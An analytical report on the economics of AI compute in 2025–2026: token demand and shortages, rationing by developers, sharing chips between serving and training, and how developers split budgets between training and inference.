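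Faster output is more expensive because it generally requires smaller batches, so each load of the parameters serves fewer users. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs Astra at up to 300 tokens a second, eight times the normal speed, for six times the price. At that speed, the chain of reasoning in the table would take 100 seconds instead of 13 minutes, and cost $9 instead of $1.51.

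### Cheaper tokens against longer tasks

Inference spending equals the number of tasks times the tokens per task times the cost per token. For a given model quality, the cost per token has fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In late September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) describes as close to Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the price.

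Customers don't save much if they keep moving to better models. GPT-5.5 cost about $30 per million output tokens this spring, and Astra, which replaced it as OpenAI's strongest model, costs $50.

Tokens per task can rise much faster than that, as the table shows. A programmer who switches from asking a chatbot ten short questions a day to giving an agent one three-hour task uses nearly 2,000 times as many tokens and spends 200 times as much.

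Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers using more. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, while total revenue has grown about 13-fold.

So far, use has grown faster than prices have fallen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use increases total spending on it. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter despite the company's price cuts.

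### Epoch AI's model of supply and demand

In May 2026, Epoch AI used its calculation for Kimi to estimate how many tokens the world could produce. It assumed that the model ran on all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Tokens in each request | World supply, output tokens per second |
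|---|---|
| 8,000 read, 1,000 written | 20 billion |
| 25,000 read, 1,000 written | 6 billion |
| 128,000 read, 1,000 written | 500 million |

Epoch AI then estimated demand from software engineers' token use. Apple reportedly allowed some of its engineers $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi along with the input. Meta's total averages about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If the same share of all engineers used tokens at Meta's average or Apple's allowance, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could supply that for short and medium requests, but probably not for the longest ones.

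The forecast of a shortage depends on demand for tokens growing faster than supply. The arithmetic capacity of the world's chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Epoch AI found that the supply of tokens from a fixed model would grow at about the slower of these rates. It estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, based on the token totals for Google and for all providers. If both rates held for a year, demand would nearly triple relative to supply.

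Tenfold annual growth now looks too high, at least for Google. The company's total token volume grew less than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, and its API volume has since been growing at less than fivefold a year. If demand grew 4.6-fold, it would rise only about a third relative to supply.

These totals are also an imperfect measure of demand, because they leave out customers whom companies turned away for lack of chips. If volume grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, the average token must have needed about a third as much capacity as before, thanks to smaller models, caching and better software, unless companies also used a larger share of their chips for inference. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models processed the tokens, and calls its estimates "highly uncertain".

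Supply may also be growing faster than the model assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, includes arithmetic speed, memory and the links between chips. Agents depend heavily on the last two, because with long contexts the chips are slowed by reading from memory, and large models have to run on many chips at once.

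By this measure, the average unit of raw computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. H100-equivalents count only arithmetic speed, so they understate how quickly developers' capacity to serve agents is growing. If demand did grow tenfold, it would have a little more than doubled relative to that capacity. If demand grew at the same rate as Google's API volume, capacity would have kept up.

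### Limits, outages and rental prices

Companies were short of chips in the first half of 2026. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March, partly because of coding tools. Amazon said that "capacity constraints" had limited its growth. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it didn't have enough compute.

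Anthropic reduced its customers' allowances during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. It also stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software such as Steinberger's OpenClaw. The Next Web explains that flat subscriptions are priced for a person typing, while an agent can make thousands of calls a day. At list prices, ten of the three-hour tasks in the table above would cost as much as a month of Anthropic's $200 plan. Even with these limits, Anthropic had trouble keeping its services running. The blogger Alderson recorded 98.92% uptime for the Claude website over 30 days, or nearly eight hours of disruption.

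OpenAI at first took advantage of Anthropic's shortage. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios, and it let subscribers use OpenClaw. By the end of September, OpenAI was cutting back too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) reported that it had halved subscription allowances, which doubles the price per token for anyone who uses a full allowance. A new $500 plan offered 25 times the usage of the $20 Plus plan, so heavy users got no volume discount.

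From 9 October, Google limited free Gemini accounts to the smaller Flash-Lite model, removing their access to Flash and Pro. Rijo notes that Google gave no reason, so saving compute is only the most likely explanation. In May, Epoch AI had predicted that a compute shortage would push everyday users towards smaller models and leave the largest ones to people who would pay more.

Chip rental prices are the most direct sign of a shortage, because they don't depend on any developer's pricing strategy. The newsletter FutureParty reported that rental prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. A developer with long contracts would have avoided most of the increase, but Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute at short notice.

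Developers charged more for urgent work but did not raise token prices across the board. Anthropic cut its prices, and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on promotion at $20 per million output tokens. Adi lists Sol's output at $10 for batch jobs, which can wait until chips are free. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises up to 2.5 times the speed, even at peak demand. This pricing encourages customers with less urgent work to use chips that would otherwise be idle, so the same number of chips can serve more people.

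It is less clear how long the shortage will last. In July, Evans argued in *Ways to think about token pricing* that it was temporary, because it came from a sudden rise in one use, software development, and a trillion dollars or more of new data centres was on the way. Later evidence fits this only partly, because OpenAI lowered its allowances and Anthropic made most of its short-term purchases after the first half of the year. Agents are also spreading to other kinds of work. OpenAI's new assistants, dots, keep working while their users are away, and OpenAI sells versions for accountants, marketers and lawyers. If they become popular, demand could take up the new capacity as it opens.

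### Has token growth raised inference's share?

Faster growth in tokens raises inference's share of compute spending only if the cost per token falls slowly enough for inference spending to outgrow R&D spending. OpenAI's total compute spending is on course to grow about 2.6-fold in 2026. If its token volume grew 4.6-fold, like that of Google's API, a 43% fall in the cost per token would keep inference's share constant. If volume grew tenfold, the cost per token would have to fall by 74%. Both declines are plausible, given how quickly chips and models are improving.

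The best estimates show no rise in inference's share of compute spending in 2026. At OpenAI the share is about the same as in 2025, a little over 40%, and at Anthropic it seems to have fallen from about 40% to about a third. If Anthropic's share stays at a third for the whole year, the two companies together will spend about 39% of their compute budgets on inference, down from 43% in 2025. The uncertainty is larger than this difference, but there is probably no more than a one in three chance that their combined share rose.

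In 2025, by contrast, inference's share of compute spending very likely rose at OpenAI. At Z.ai, it grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. A company with few users can see its inference share jump when more arrive, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already spending heavily on serving by 2026.

Rationing also holds down inference's share of compute spending, as when a developer halves usage allowances or gives free users a smaller model. R&D uses a growing number of tokens too, for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and coding agents, so the boom in tokens has increased spending on both inference and R&D.

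## Moving chips between serving customers and training

A developer that runs short of chips for customers can ration its products, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, or take chips from its own researchers. How well the second option works depends on how easily the same chips can switch between serving and training or research. Chips move fairly easily between serving and small experiments but are hard to move in and out of a large pretraining run. Reinforcement learning falls in between, so chips are becoming more interchangeable as it takes up more of training.

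### What each job needs from its chips

Pretraining spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must exchange results many times in every training step. NVIDIA explains that small delays in these exchanges add up until the chips are waiting for data and adding more of them no longer speeds up training. One slow link can delay the whole step. A pretraining cluster therefore needs chips that are all connected by fast links, and preferably identical, for weeks. If some machines drop out, the run usually has to restart from a saved copy. The cluster's location hardly matters, provided there is enough power.

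When a developer serves a model to customers, each copy runs on its own small group of chips, often a single server or rack, and the groups don't have to be synchronised. Generating tokens depends mainly on memory bandwidth and is economical only with many users at once, so a few borrowed chips are little use for serving a large model. Customers also want quick answers, so it helps to have chips near them. Anthropic says its contract with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe for its customers there.

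Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work, because the model generates attempts at a task, as it would generate answers for customers, and is then trained on them. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, to act as agents, and generating the attempts took more than 70% of the training time. Separate copies of the model can generate attempts on scattered chips, much as in serving, and a training job can wait a few seconds for an answer when a customer can't. But every copy needs the new parameters after each training step.

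The demand for chips is also uneven. Three-quarters of the attempts finished in 30% or less of the time the slowest one took, which left many chips idle at the end of each round. In another test, the number of attempts in a round peaked at 5.7 times the normal batch. A job with such uneven demand benefits from chips it can borrow for a few minutes.

Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI used to concentrate on what pretraining could achieve. Over the past two years, he said, the company has paid more attention to how well a model runs at inference, partly because reinforcement learning depends on it.

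### DeepSeek's days and nights

The most detailed public account of sharing chips comes from DeepSeek and is reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, the same chips it used for training. It ran inference on all its nodes (servers with eight chips each) during the busy daytime hours, then moved some to research and training at night. Over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time, serving used 278 nodes (2,224 chips) at its peak and 226.75 nodes (1,814 chips) on average.

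Serving therefore took 5,442 of the 6,672 node-hours that the 278 nodes could provide that day. The remaining 1,230 node-hours, or 9,840 chip-hours, were about 18% of the total. How many chips researchers had at any one time depended on how the load changed from hour to hour. The table shows simplified days with the same peak and average as DeepSeek's, each with one level of serving by day and a lower one at night.

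| Length of night | Nodes serving by day | Nodes serving at night | Chips free at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 278 | 73 | 1,640 |
| 8 hours | 278 | 124 | 1,230 |
| 12 hours | 278 | 176 | 820 |

At this rate, the spare hours would equal the 2.79 million chip-hours of V3's final training run in a little over nine months. But DeepSeek could hardly have trained V3 that way, because training would have had to stop every morning and too few chips would be free on any of these nights. The run used 2,048 H800s, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. Chips that are free only at night are better suited to short experiments and to generating synthetic data and attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning.

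It is unclear whether "all nodes" meant every node DeepSeek had or only a pool for its chatbot and API, so these figures don't give the split for the whole company. They do show how much the split can depend on how the costs are counted. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) puts the day's cost at $87,072, at $2 per chip-hour. This charges serving only for the nodes it used. Charging it for all 278 nodes for the whole day would give $106,752, 23% more for the same work.

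DeepSeek also offered a night-time discount (Wenxuecity, 2025). Such a discount shifts some customer usage into the quiet hours, which leaves fewer chips for researchers then.

Anthropic's peak-hour limits had a similar effect. They applied between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europeans and Americans were both at work, according to Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026). Anthropic dropped them for its Pro and Max plans once it had more capacity, including chips rented from SpaceX, according to Ojha's *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*.

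### Work that can wait

Much of the spare capacity comes in gaps far shorter than a night. Gao and colleagues examined a day of Microsoft's serving traffic in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. A company with enough chips for that minute would have about 41% of them to spare on average. Within one five-minute window, the busiest second had more than four times as many requests as the average second.

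A company can use these gaps only for work that it can interrupt. Customers provide some of this work through discounted batch requests, and researchers provide more, such as tests of a new model. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes software that spreads inference jobs that have no tight deadlines across whatever mix of chips is free.

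In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a week of traffic on 1,100 chips at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The chips served models that mostly had few requests. The researchers calculated that if each model gave up its chips after a minute without requests, other work could use about 38% of all chip-time. Half of the idle periods would last about a minute or less, but 59% of the idle chip-time would fall in periods of more than an hour.

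That figure is an upper limit because it assumes an endless supply of other work that always fits the free chips. A frontier developer's main models are also seldom idle for a whole minute, so the figure may apply better to older models kept available for a minority of users. The Stack reported that OpenAI brought back several of these in August 2025, after users objected to having GPT-5 imposed on them.

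The figure also depends on how quickly the chips can return to serving customers. *ModelLess* keeps an idle model's parameters in the server's main memory, so the model can start serving again in about 4 seconds, compared with more than 4 minutes for a cold start. With a 4-minute delay, less than 8% of chip-time would be available, because most services would miss their response-time targets.

Gao and colleagues avoid switching by keeping two models loaded on the same chips. Customers' requests take priority, and reinforcement learning uses whatever capacity is left. When the researchers replayed a day of real requests on eight chips, serving used only 18.9% of the chips' computing power on average. In their tests, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than with a fixed set of chips, and serving still met its response-time targets. Much of that speedup must come from having more chips to use.

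The tests used at most 112 chips and no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Sharing a chip's memory is harder with large models. Shi and colleagues calculate that a second model of 373 gigabytes, split across eight chips, would take up a third of each chip's memory, leaving less room for the stored text of customers' conversations.

### Older chips

Developers move some chips to a different use permanently. OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts, so it keeps its older chips when newer ones arrive. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 of Nvidia's Hopper chips for every newer Blackwell chip. Hopper chips were therefore about 60% of the two generations by number but only 37% by computing speed. A developer that wants a uniform cluster of new chips for its largest training run can use its older ones to serve customers and run experiments.

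SpaceX did something similar when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic and kept training Grok on newer chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design*, the site's mix of chip generations was a handicap in training but not in serving, because in training faster chips have to wait for slower ones. The mix can't have made training impossible, since xAI had trained earlier versions of Grok there.

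Serving sometimes uses the newest chips instead of older ones, because agents with long histories benefit from the larger memory and faster links of the newest racks. Serving and training can then compete for the same hardware.

### What keeps chips in one job

The most lasting barrier is the chip's design. Nvidia's H20, the chip in Ant Group's study, has about 15% of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic but roughly 20% more memory bandwidth. It can generate tokens about as fast as an H100 when memory bandwidth is the limit, but matching the H100's pretraining speed would take nearly seven times as many chips. Designers of inference-only chips can go further and leave out the fast links and higher-precision arithmetic that training uses.

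Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, lists OpenAI's planned capacity as at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of custom chips developed with Broadcom. If the custom chips turned out to be suitable only for serving customers, OpenAI could not use 38% of this capacity for pretraining.

Software can be a barrier to moving chips between serving and training, even when the hardware suits both. DeepSeek's V4 model ran badly on AMD chips at launch, and engineers made it more than 100 times faster by day 26, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. In the first days, spare AMD chips would have been almost useless for serving it. Anthropic has had to write its own inference engine and low-level code for Amazon's Trainium chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*. It has also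 built a system that assigns work to Trainium, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Forlini reports that this took years of investment.

Using one model for many products also helps. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI dropped its Sora video models, which were built very differently from the GPT series, but kept image generation, which is based on the GPT design.

Distance between clusters matters most for training. Serving clusters are often in different data centres from training clusters, and the links between data centres are much slower than those inside them. This makes serving clusters unsuitable for an ordinary pretraining run and complicates their use in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that copying a model from one cluster to another could take up to 145 seconds even over a fast link. Because more than 95% of the parameters stay the same from one step to the next, they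 send only the changes, which takes less than 20 seconds over a link 20 times slower.

Contracts can also limit what a chip is used for. When cloud companies sell access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the chips but may not be able to reassign them to research. Epoch AI estimates that serving these customers used about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If serving all customers used 40%, about a quarter of Anthropic's serving capacity may have been unavailable for research.

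Other contracts let a developer rent extra chips at short notice, which makes it easier to meet a surge in demand without taking chips from research. Anthropic did this on a huge scale in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Over three months, that is nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill for the third quarter. But Anthropic could lose these chips quickly, because either side can give 90 days' notice to end the agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. If SpaceX did this before replacements were ready, Anthropic would have to choose between customers and researchers when allocating its remaining chips.

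### When launches took chips from research

The best-documented case followed OpenAI's launch of a new image generator in March 2025. The images went viral, and ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour. Brockman later said that OpenAI had made "very painful decisions" to move a lot of compute from research to serving, which he described as "sacrificing the future for the present" (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*). Altman said the company had borrowed capacity from research and slowed the release of features (Windows Central, *Sam Altman says OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things*).

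eDiscovery Today's *Capacity Issues* (2025) reports that Altman warned users at the time to expect delays to new releases, but he didn't say which ones. Neither he nor Brockman said how many chips moved or for how long. Brockman gave his account while OpenAI was arguing for more spending on data centres, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. But two executives described the transfer independently of that campaign's figures, and there is little reason to doubt that it happened.

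In later surges, developers reportedly limited customers' access. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman prioritized giving paying ChatGPT users more usage, then providing the capacity already promised to API customers. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers because demand for Astra was too high. It had similarly paused sign-ups for its $20 plan in November 2023. Its head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said in 2026 that it was "pulling all the levers possible", which might have included moving chips from research, though Osmonbekov doesn't report any such move. Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July 2026 after demand for its Kimi K3 model surged (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

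A company that limits customers' use hasn't necessarily run out of chips. Anthropic restricted subscribers at busy times in the first half of 2026, when, by an estimate that Downing reports, less than a third of its compute went to serving customers. Some of its other chips may have been hard to switch to serving, and management may have thought the research was worth more than the lost sales.

### What a reported split can hide

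It is hard to tell from a yearly average how a company used its chips in any particular month. A company that spends 35% of its chip time on serving for ten months and 65% for two months averages 40%, the same as a company that spends 40% every month. Smaller transfers may not be noticeable in the yearly average at all. Moving a tenth of the research chips to serving for one month uses less than 1% of a year's research chip time, though a project that loses all its chips for that month still loses a month of work.

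Averages also understate how large a single training run can be. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, uses 60% of its chip time for R&D, and uses a tenth of that R&D time for final training runs. Final training then uses an average of 60,000 H100-equivalents over the year. But if the company does all its final training in one three-month run, it can use 240,000 at once, and more if it borrows chips from serving customers.

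It is hard to infer a company's training plans from the data centres it is building, because capacity bought to serve customers can later train models if the chips are suitable and the links between them are fast enough. Capacity built for training can also switch to serving customers, as happened at Colossus 1. Some capacity may end up with other companies. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, based on conversations with brokers, that some AI developers seemed to have rented more servers than they needed.

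Even a site that cannot host a pretraining run may contribute to training. If post-training takes half of a final run's chip-hours (little more than a guess), and generating the model's attempts at tasks takes 70% of that half, then about 35% of the run's chip-hours could be used in data centres that appear only to serve customers.

The type of chip and the network are therefore better evidence of how a site will be used than its size or stated purpose. A large order of inference-only chips is a fairly firm sign that the capacity will go to running models, though some of that could be for reinforcement learning. A large, tightly linked cluster of general-purpose chips shows that a company could do a big pretraining run there, but not that it plans to.

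## Choosing between more training and more inference

When the same chips can train models or serve them, a developer has to decide which use is worth more. Spending on serving brings in revenue straight away, as long as customers are waiting for capacity. OpenAI earned about $1.56 for each dollar it spent on serving in 2025. Training earns nothing until the model is ready, but can then make every answer better or cheaper, so its value depends on how much people will use the model.

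### When serving overtakes the final run

Suppose a model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and later processes T tokens for users. By the 6-operation and 2-operation rules, training takes 6ND operations and serving takes 2NT. The two are equal when:

- 2NT = 6ND, so T = 3D

N cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the model's size. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches this point after serving 45 trillion. That would take about a week at the rate Google's Gemini 4 Neon processed API tokens after its launch. It would take somewhat longer if many of those tokens were cached input, which takes much less computation.

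Serving often uses chips less efficiently than training, so it overtakes training sooner in chip time than in operations:

- T = 3D × (serving utilisation ÷ training utilisation)

| Training utilisation | Serving utilisation | Tokens served at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 45 trillion |
| 25% | 10% | 18 trillion |
| 50% | 50% for input, 1% for output | 1.2 trillion |

The last row uses the assumptions in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024), including an average request of 70 input and 215 output tokens. The paper's 1% figure is very low for a busy service, which can batch many users' requests together, so the second row is probably closer to current practice.

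Past this point, serving costs more than the final training run, but it may still cost less than all the R&D behind the model. If the final run accounts for a tenth of that R&D spending, serving costs as much as the R&D only at ten times the break-even volume, or 180 trillion tokens in the second row. In 2024, OpenAI spent almost four times as much on serving as on its final runs, but only a little over a third as much as on all its R&D compute.

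### Smaller models, trained for longer

A smaller model is cheaper to serve, so a developer that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more data. To work out how much, researchers start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022:

- loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to hundreds of training runs. Increasing either parameters or data lowers the loss, with diminishing returns. For a fixed amount of training compute, loss is lowest at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, but this ratio doesn't account for the compute used to serve the model.

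In 2023, Sardana and colleagues included inference compute in the calculation. For a fixed loss, they find the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that minimise total compute, 6ND + 2NT, where T is the number of tokens processed in inference. In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss takes more training compute but reduces the total by 17%. If expected demand is 10 trillion tokens, replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data reduces the total by 28%.

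*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the demand at which a smaller model starts to pay off:

- break-even tokens = extra training operations ÷ operations saved per token served

In the 13-billion example, the figures imply that the smaller model takes about 7 × 10²¹ more operations to train but saves 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token at inference, so it uses less compute overall after about 0.6 trillion inference tokens.

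The developer has to choose the model's size before it knows the demand. Because the saving from a smaller model is proportional to the number of tokens served, expected demand determines whether that model saves compute on average. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of processing 4 trillion tokens and a 75% chance of processing only 0.2 trillion. Expected demand is then 1.15 trillion tokens, so the smaller model saves compute on average, even though it will probably use more compute overall than the larger one.

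The case for smaller models is stronger when serving uses chips inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues find that replacing a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that processes 2 trillion tokens with the best alternative saves hardly any operations. But the Chinchilla model costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality, mainly because they assume that generating output uses chips very inefficiently.

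There is less evidence about how far a developer can go in training a small model on more data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, and the loss kept falling even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio they tested only on their smallest model. But they also found that a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimates the benefit of the extra data. Meta was already using a high ratio by 2024, when it trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

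Reasoning at run time makes small models even more attractive. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt each problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. For a fixed inference budget, halving a model's size allows twice as many attempts. They fitted their scaling laws to 106 models and found that the best model was much smaller and trained for much longer than the Chinchilla law recommends. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and counting any correct attempt as success assumes someone can tell which attempt is correct. Roberts and colleagues also set separate budgets for training and inference, so their result concerns model size rather than how to divide a single budget.

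Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for training a smaller model on more data, because a smaller model is also cheaper to run during training. In a 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, chip designer Reiner Pope suggested that pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving should each cost about the same. Pope guessed that a leading model has about 100 billion active parameters and processes 50 million tokens a second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla rule would recommend 2 trillion training tokens for a model that size, but making the costs roughly equal would take closer to 200 trillion, or 100 times as many. These inputs are all guesses, and Pope noted that developers should count on less use than this because some models fail.

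### The argument for equal budgets

In 2024, Ege Erdil applied similar reasoning to whole budgets in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Erdil used the rule of thumb that a developer can use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, or the reverse, without changing how well the model performs. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it increases training to 10 units and cuts inference to 10, performance stays the same and total compute falls from 101 units to 20.

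The same method works for other exchange rates. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^b lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^a. With X for training and Y for inference, a shift of size t changes the total to:

- total = X × 10^(bt) + Y × 10^(−at)

If the split is already the cheapest one, a very small shift in either direction leaves the total unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero at t = 0 gives bX = aY, so:

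- training's share = a ÷ (a + b)

With the one-for-one rule, each use gets half. If a tenfold increase in training saved a hundredfold of inference, training would get two-thirds.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists several ways to trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. Longer training and distillation reduce the compute needed for inference, while step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts reduce the compute needed for training. Erdil cites estimates of how large some of these trades can be. The last column below applies the formula to those estimates.

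| Technique | Range in training compute | Matching range in inference compute | Training's best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, trained for longer | 16x | 5x | 37% |
| Searching through possible moves, as in game-playing programs | 40x | 40x | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10x | 28x | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000x | 1,000,000x | 67% |

These shares use the average exchange rate over each range, and the rate at a company's actual position could be quite different. But training's share would reach 90% only if a tenfold increase in training compute cut inference compute by a factor of a billion, and none of the techniques comes close to that. Sardana and colleagues' 30-billion example uses a different method and gives a similar result, with figures implying that the cheaper model uses roughly 60% of its total compute for training and 40% for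 serving.

The argument's main weakness is that it leaves out experiments. Erdil compared only the training of one generation of models with a year of inference. The two were then roughly equal, because OpenAI was processing about 36 trillion tokens a year, and training on 10 trillion tokens took as many operations as serving 30 trillion. By 2025 they were no longer close. GPT-5's final training run probably cost less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on inference that year. Erdil had warned that a company might exhaust the known ways of using extra training to reduce inference and still have a large inference bill. That may have happened, or OpenAI may have expected to replace GPT-5 too soon to justify a larger run.

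OpenAI's total R&D and serving budgets were much closer to equal in 2025, which only weakly supports the argument. Research can also make a model cheaper to run, so the same logic could apply to experiments, but nobody has measured how much inference compute each unit of experimental compute saves.

A developer pays for training once but pays for extra reasoning with every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so expensive reasoning may be a reasonable stopgap while a cheaper model is in development.

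### Competition and short lives

R&D still gets more than half of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, which equal budgets can't explain. Competition is an obvious possible reason. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on the marketplace OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by about 96% in a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share.

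OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so these rates are probably too high for large businesses. They also vary by use, with a half-life of nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play. The typical leading model's share fell, but its revenue on the platform was almost unchanged after a year because the market had grown about twelvefold.

The sooner a model is replaced, the harder it is to recover its cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% margin, a model must reach annualised revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable* (2026) that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during the four months GPT-5 was its flagship, after spending $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the model's release.

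More frequent releases add little to R&D spending by themselves, because final training runs are a small part of it. If OpenAI had spent twice as much on final runs in 2024, R&D's share of compute would have risen only from 74% to 75%. Competition raises R&D spending more by forcing companies to do research than by making them release models more often. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose nearly 90% of its market share in a year.

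That explains why no developer can stop doing research, but not why research should cost more than serving. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company that chooses its model's size, its training data and how many tokens it sells. Better models command higher prices. If the price rises with the logarithm of quality, the industry spends more on training than would maximise profit. Current spending makes sense only if the price rises almost in proportion to quality. But the paper leaves out rivals, experiments and preparation for a larger market next year, any of which could justify more spending.

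### Experiments that serve many models

Much of what a developer learns for one model remains useful after that model is outdated. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries forward, such as data, methods and pretrained models, loses 40 to 50% of its value a year, while a single model loses 96%. They conclude that a developer's spending should not be treated as an investment in a single version.

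An experiment also costs the same however many customers benefit from it. If OpenAI spends $21 billion on serving in 2026, a discovery that makes serving 1% cheaper would save it $210 million that year. The same discovery would have saved MiniMax about $500,000 in 2025. Large developers can therefore justify many more experiments, but small ones still have to run a minimum number to produce a competitive model.

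This explains well why MiniMax spent almost four times as much on R&D compute as on serving. It explains less about OpenAI, whose serving is hundreds of times larger than MiniMax's. A fixed research budget would become a smaller share of spending as the company grew, so OpenAI's research budget must have been growing almost as fast as its sales.

### Research for next year's customers

R&D spending pays off later, when a growing company has more customers. In an example from a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a company's compute will triple next year, and half of that larger total will serve customers. To spend as much compute on R&D now as it will spend on serving customers then, the company would need 1.5 times its current compute.

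The gap is smaller if research pays off sooner. Suppose serving grows by a factor of g each year, and the company sets its R&D spending equal to its serving spending L years from now. Then:

- R&D's share = g^L ÷ (1 + g^L)

| Annual growth | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2x | 54% | 59% | 67% |
| 3x | 57% | 63% | 75% |
| 4x | 59% | 67% | 80% |

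Compute spending is growing about 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. R&D's share is about 56% at OpenAI in 2025, and 60% rising to two-thirds at Anthropic. At those growth rates, a delay of roughly three to six months fits these shares. That is plausible for work on a single model, which may reach customers within a few months and lose much of its market share soon after. But it is easy to find a delay that fits three numbers, so this is weak evidence.

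Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar explanation to Patel in February 2026, using invented round numbers. A model that cost $1 billion to train might earn $4 billion the next year and cost $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. If the company is also spending $10 billion on the next model that year, it loses money even though each model is profitable.

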